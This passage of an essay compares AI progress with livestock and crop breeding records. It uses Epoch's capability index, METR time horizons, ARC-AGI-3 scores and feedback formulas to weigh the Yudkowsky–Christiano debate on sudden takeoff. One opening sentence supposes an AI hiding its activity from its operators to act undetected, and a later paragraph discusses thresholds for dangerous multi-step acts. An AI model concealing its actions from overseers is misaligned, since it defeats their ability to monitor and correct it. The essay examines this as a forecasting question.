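Yudkowsky also rejected the assumption that a system with 95 per cent of the technology will have nearly as much effect on the world as one with all of it. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency built from nearly all of the same ideas was handling a tenth as many transactions. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, added little to existing AI techniques but broke the trend in playing strength. Some effects depend on reaching a particular level of capability. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of its activity from its operators would have good reason to do nothing suspicious, while one that could hide everything could act undetected.

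His broader complaint was that Christiano argued from ignorance, noting that AI development differs from evolution and then assuming smooth progress by default. The breeding records partly address this by providing a few cases, independent of both human evolution and ordinary engineering, in which people pursued a fixed target by a process they did not understand and generally made steady gains.

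### Steady gains and a change of slope

If AI behaves like a breeding programme, the abilities that developers select for should improve steadily, and the rate should change when they adopt a better method. Other abilities may change unexpectedly. Progress should eventually slow, though the high-oil maize was still improving after a century.

The broadest measure of AI ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research institute Epoch AI calculates from nearly 40 benchmarks. According to Globaia, a website that charts the data, the index uses results from models tested on several benchmarks to estimate how difficult each benchmark is, and gives every model a single score. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

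According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that the frontier has advanced linearly, at 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models in September 2024.

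The table compares some record-setting models with a line drawn from the first one at that rate. GPT-6 Astra's score comes from Epoch's September 2026 page on the model.

| Model | Released | ECI | Line of 14 points a year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 136.6 | 0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.3 | +2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 144.3 | +0.3 |
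| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 144.9 | +2.2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 149.3 | +0.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 164.3 | +2.7 |

The largest difference equals about ten weeks of progress, and o1-mini's score is uncertain by several points. The biggest step between neighbouring models in 2024 was from o1-mini to o1, which gained 6 points in three months, a gain that would have taken nine months at the earlier rate. AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years of earlier progress and large if it equals more. Here a moderate jump would be at least 80 points and a large one more than 800.

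So far this looks much like the Holsteins after genomic selection: a new method arrived and the slope became nearly twice as steep, with no visible jump in level. Epoch AI also reports that models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, which suggests that the method itself mattered. But developers put much of their effort into reasoning, so the other models may have improved slowly because they received less work.

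An average over dozens of benchmarks would also hide a jump in one ability. The research organisation METR estimates a second measure, a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. The horizon doubled every 131 days when METR fitted a trend from 2023, and every 89 days when it started from 2024. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth.

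The horizon grows exponentially, so Epoch AI takes its logarithm, which turns the trend into roughly a straight line. Epoch AI finds a 40 per cent acceleration in October 2024, close to the bend in the ECI. Broiler weight also grew at a steady percentage rate, but much more slowly, at about 3 per cent a year, while a horizon that doubles every 131 days grows nearly sevenfold in a year.

### How a steady trait produces a sudden score

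Single benchmarks often show what looks like a jump, and breeders know one reason why. Some traits are all or nothing, such as whether a ewe has twins, even though many genes and circumstances contribute to them. Breeders treat these as threshold traits. They assume a hidden quantity that varies along a bell curve, and an animal shows the trait if its value exceeds a fixed level. The share of animals that do so is:

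share = Φ((hidden mean − threshold) / standard deviation)

Φ is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a given point. Suppose the hidden mean starts three standard deviations below the threshold and selection raises it by half a standard deviation every generation.

| Generation | Hidden mean, relative to the threshold | Animals with the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0.1% |
| 2 | −2 | 2.3% |
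| 4 | −1 | 16% |
| 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 8 | +1 | 84% |
| 10 | +2 | 98% |

The share hardly moves over the first two generations, but between generations 4 and 8 it rises from 16 to 84 per cent. Although the breeder makes the same amount of progress in each generation, someone who could see only the animals would report a long failure, a breakthrough and then a plateau.

A benchmark works much the same way, but with tasks that vary in difficulty instead of animals that vary. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player must discover, and people can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score when the test came out in March 2026 was 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent at the start of September on the foundation's standard setup. The score rose about 30 points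 in four months and another 32 in six weeks, which looks like a sharp acceleration.

Converted to positions on a bell curve, the three scores are −2.6, −0.5 and +0.3 standard deviations. On this scale, scores rose by about 0.5 standard deviations a month up to July and about 0.6 a month after that, so most of the apparent acceleration disappears. The conversion is approximate because it treats each score as the share of tasks passed and assumes that task difficulty follows a bell curve, and both are only roughly true.

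The same conversion can make almost any jump look smooth, so a forecaster needs independent evidence about the hidden trait. The ECI provides a little, since it rose at an ordinary rate while ARC-AGI-3 scores rose sharply. Belyaev's group could have looked for a steady fall in the foxes' stress hormones as the elite class grew.

Long tasks can also turn small improvements into large ones. If a model makes fatal errors at a constant rate, its chance of finishing a task falls as the task gets longer. Its 50 per cent time horizon is 0.69 divided by the error rate. At one fatal error per 100 minutes, the horizon is 69 minutes, and halving the error rate doubles it. The calculation is nearly the same as the one for copying a skill from person to person. If the error rate shrinks by a steady percentage, the horizon grows exponentially.

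Yudkowsky's worry about thresholds in the world remains. If a dangerous act requires a model to complete a hundred steps without a mistake, the important question is when it can first do so. A model that is 95 per cent reliable at each step will succeed about once in 170 attempts, and one that is 99 per cent reliable will succeed more than once in three. People who measure reliability per step can see the hidden trait improving steadily, but those who wait for the first success get no warning.

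The setup around a model can affect its score as much as the model itself. GPT-6 Astra had a standard score of 62.7 per cent, but on the same day it scored 99.9 per cent with software that included features OpenAI designed for managing its working memory. On the bell curve, the difference is 2.8 standard deviations, about as much as the best standard score had gained since March. Victorian racing times similarly fell when jockeys began to crouch, and that improvement should not be credited to the horses.

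### Unselected abilities and signs of slowing

Claude Opus 4.6 shows how uneven an AI's abilities can be. METR put its time horizon at about 12 hours, but it scored only 0.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which was the top score when the benchmark was released. Developers had apparently been selecting for abilities that included completing long programming tasks but not solving unfamiliar puzzles. Chimpanzees similarly evolved excellent memories but very little culture.

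Scores on the puzzles then rose very fast. Developers may have begun to train for that kind of task, as breeders turned to breast meat, or general ability may already have been close to the level the puzzles required. The scores alone don't show which. They also illustrate why AI has almost no long records of unselected abilities. Publishing a test gives developers something new to select for, whereas recording infertility in Holsteins did not lead breeders to select for it.

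If developers simply turned to an ability they had neglected, the episode resembles what Christiano says happened in evolution. He accepts that such shifts are common within individual training runs, and denies only that the whole field will ignore something important and then suddenly start working on it. A few puzzles are probably too narrow to count as evidence against his view, and an ability with large economic or military effects would be a better test.

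The ECI shows no sign of slowing so far. METR's measure has become hard to interpret because Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, and METR considers measurements above that unreliable with its current tasks. The fox researchers had the same problem when most of their pups reached the elite class, which was the highest they had.

Progress on individual benchmarks slows as scores approach the maximum. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent on a corrected set in September 2026. It can't rise much further, just as the low-oil maize stopped changing when there was almost no oil left to remove. That kind of plateau is not evidence about mathematical ability. Steady improvement also doesn't show how much room remains, since the high-oil maize and the running mice both improved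 for many generations and only the mice then stopped.

### When the product works on the programme

Unlike cattle, AI systems now do some of the research that produces their successors. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led less than 1 per cent of the company's AI research in February and 26 per cent in August. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to rate the work. "Leads" is also a threshold, so part of the rise may reflect many tasks crossing it at about the same time.

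A simple limit shows how much such help could speed up research. Suppose that the AI's share takes no time at all, and that people spend all their time on what remains. The whole programme then runs faster by a factor of:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − share done by AI)

If AI does 26 per cent of the work, the overall speedup is at most a factor of 1.35. The limit rises to 2 if AI does half the work and to 10 if it does 90 per cent. The speedup grows slowly at first and then steeply as AI's share rises, because the remaining human work limits the overall pace. The formula assumes a fixed list of necessary tasks. It could understate the benefit if AI does useful experiments that people would never have tried, or overstate it if computing power is the bottleneck.

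A speed-up of that size would still barely show in the ECI. If all of AI research had run 35 per cent faster for the six months to August, the index would have gained an extra 2.5 points, while Epoch's 90 per cent range for a single model, o3, is more than 3 points wide. The straight line therefore shows that there was no dramatic feedback by September 2026, but feedback may have begun on a smaller scale.

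A trend can also stay straight while its causes change. Oil content in the Illinois maize rose steadily even as its heritability fell sharply, because the ears became more varied. AI progress might similarly be getting harder, with growing computing power and help from AI making up the difference. AI would then be contributing to its own progress even though the trend stayed straight.

Whether feedback leads to a takeoff depends on its strength. Suppose that each improvement in AI makes possible a further improvement r times as large, which makes possible another, and so on. The total is:

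1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r), if r is less than 1

Feedback doubles the original improvement when r is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten when r is 0.9. When r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. Yudkowsky makes the same point with a nuclear reactor, in which each neutron releases others. The reaction dies out if every 1,000 neutrons lead to 999 in the next round, and keeps growing if they lead to 1,001. After 10,000 rounds, the first reaction has shrunk to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting size, and the second has grown to about 22,000 times its starting size.

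Christiano expects an AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before one that is excellent at it. Yudkowsky does not dispute the order but thinks the interval could be a month or even an hour. In the formula, r can rise smoothly through 0.9 to 1, with progress speeding up well before r reaches 1. People would notice the speedup only if each round of improvement took long enough for them to measure it.

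Dairy breeding has a weak feedback loop of its own, since the records from each generation of cows make the next DNA predictions more accurate. But accuracy cannot exceed 1, and in the earlier illustration even a perfect test would have raised the yearly gain by only a third. Breeders also have to wait for a calf to grow up. AI developers similarly have to wait for experiments to run and new models to train. An AI researcher that thought a hundred times faster would still have to wait for these unless it found a way to shorten them.
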